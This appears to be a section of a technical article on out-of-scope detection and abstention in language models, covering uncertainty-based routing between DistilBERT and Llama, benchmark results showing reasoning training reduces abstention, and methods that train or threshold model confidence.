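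### Passing on only the doubtful inputs

The two kinds of model can share the work. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, built a system called UDRIL around DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT:

1. DistilBERT predicts the intent of a request.
2. A clustering model tries to reconstruct DistilBERT's vector for the request from patterns in the training data. A large error suggests that the request is unfamiliar or that the prediction is wrong.
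3. If the error is below a threshold, the system uses DistilBERT's answer.
4. Otherwise, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model receives descriptions of DistilBERT's three most probable intents. It either picks one or answers "out of scope".

Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to classify and abstain without any real outliers, and found that five requests per intent were enough. Each training request appears twice, first with DistilBERT's candidate intents and the correct intent as the target, then with three wrong intents as the candidates and "out of scope" as the target. The second copy serves as an outlier because its correct intent is hidden, and kFolden also creates outliers by hiding a text's known class.

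They tested UDRIL on real requests to three shopping and gaming chatbots. These are the average F1 scores at three thresholds and with every request passed on:

| Requests passed to Llama | Llama without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 60.7% | 72.2% |
| More | 62.4% | 75.2% |
| Most permissive threshold | 62.8% | 76.1% |
| All | 62.3% | 75.7% |

Sending every request to Llama was no better than sending only the doubtful ones. In an earlier study, Claude 3 Haiku scored 74.5% on its own.

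Depending on the threshold and the chatbot, UDRIL passed to Llama 70% to 98% of the out-of-scope requests and 40% to 97% of the supported requests that DistilBERT had mislabelled. The savings depend on how many requests are supported. About 68% of the gaming chatbot's test requests were out of scope, and UDRIL passed on at least 79% of those, so Llama must have handled more than half of all requests even at the strictest threshold.

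In this design, out-of-scope requests that DistilBERT answers confidently never reach Llama, and Llama can't choose the right intent if it isn't among the three candidates. Llama also rejects requests it should accept. When every request from the company's own system was passed to the fine-tuned Llama, about half of those it rejected were in scope.

*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) varies the number of candidate intents, listing the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to 85%. In conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot, shortening the list raised DeepSeek-R1's out-of-scope F1 from 33% to 45%, but judging by the published scores, only 27 test utterances were out of scope. On a larger set of television dialogue, it made little difference to out-of-scope detection.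 Passing only uncertain utterances to Llama 3 cut the average delay from 4.0 to 2.2 seconds.

A classifier trained on generated examples could replace DistilBERT in such a system. If it were less confident on novel inputs, more of them would reach the language model.

### Does reasoning help a model abstain?

The largest test of abstention in language models is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). It contains over 35,000 questions from 20 datasets that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some have a false premise or no known answer, and others leave out essential information. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The main score for each of 20 models was the share of these questions on which it abstained. A smaller language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

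Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the versions they were built from and found that training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. The drop occurred even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training raises accuracy. The reasoning often included doubts, but the final answer was still definite. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model to do so.

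AbstentionBench tests question answering, not classification, and its models are from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, but newer studies report similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models from six families, including Qwen3. These models abstained less reliably than people did, and their gap between answering and abstaining was larger than in the versions without reasoning training. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a study of instructions to robots, GPT 5.4 abstained less as its reasoning effort increased.

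Newer releases are not always better at abstaining. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents stop when they should. GPT-5 succeeded in 73.2% of runs and the newer GPT-5.5 in 67.7%, while Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 79.4%.

The weakness seems fixable. Tsvilodub and colleagues fine-tuned four small reasoning models with a reward that penalises further reasoning once the model has established whether essential information is missing. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A developer who uses a prompted classifier should still test it with reasoning on and off, because more reasoning could make it more likely to assign a novel text to a known class.

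### Training a language model to abstain

Some methods train a model to say that it doesn't know. TruthRL, for example, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, argue that this works mainly because the model gets better at answering. They break down the error rate among answered questions at coverage $c$ as

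$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$r_0$ is the error rate before training, when the model answers every question. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of abstentions on questions the original model got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 20 questions, including 15 it used to get wrong, and makes four fewer errors on the other 80. That leaves 11 errors in 80 answers, or 13.8%. Without those four corrections, the error rate would be 18.8%.

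Across nine combinations of model and dataset, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions the original model got wrong. The original model did about as well (84.6%) when it abstained using a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly and left abstention to a separate confidence score with a threshold. At the same coverage, their method's average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's. That advantage came entirely from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B, and their method did slightly worse on the other two. The stronger argument for a separate threshold is that it can produce any coverage without retraining, whereas changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining and retraining usually moved coverage by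 less than five points.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the threshold outside the model, but trains the model's stated confidence. The model gets a reward for a right answer and an equal penalty for a wrong one, and both grow with the answer's confidence rank. In a batch of four, the amounts from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. The AURC gives errors the same weights, so Traub and colleagues' objection to that measure also applies to the reward.

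After training on questions that require several facts, Qwen2.5-7B had an AURC of 0.44, compared with 0.56 after training for correctness alone (lower is better). Better ranking explains much of this gain. On questions that all the trained versions got right or all got wrong, the new version's average confidence was 0.89 when right and 0.52 when wrong, compared with 1.00 and 0.98 for the version trained only for correctness. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, who criticize models that learn to make the decision themselves.

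The practical gain was small on medical exam questions, where Luo and colleagues aimed for 75% accuracy. Their model answered only 3% of the questions and got 30 of those 38 right, or 78.9%. A rival method that rewards calibrated confidence got 13 of 18 right, and would have met the target if it had got 14 of the 18.

### When a small classifier is still the sensible choice

None of these comparisons includes a classifier trained on generated examples, so the evidence for choosing one over a large language model is indirect. Such a classifier makes most sense when the classes are stable, the developer has at least a few thousand labelled texts, and traffic is heavy enough for the savings on each input to outweigh a few hours of generation. The case is stronger if the texts are confidential, if answers must arrive within a fraction of a second, or if someone has to set and certify the abstention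 rate.

A prompted model is the better choice if the labels change from one customer to the next or hardly any labelled examples exist. It is also worth trying first when traffic is light, because a day's work on a prompt may make training a classifier unnecessary. If most inputs are familiar but mistakes on the rest would be serious, a small classifier that passes the inputs it is unsure about to a language model is probably better than either alone. In each case, the developer needs a sample of real inputs, including novel ones, and should compare the candidates at the same coverage.
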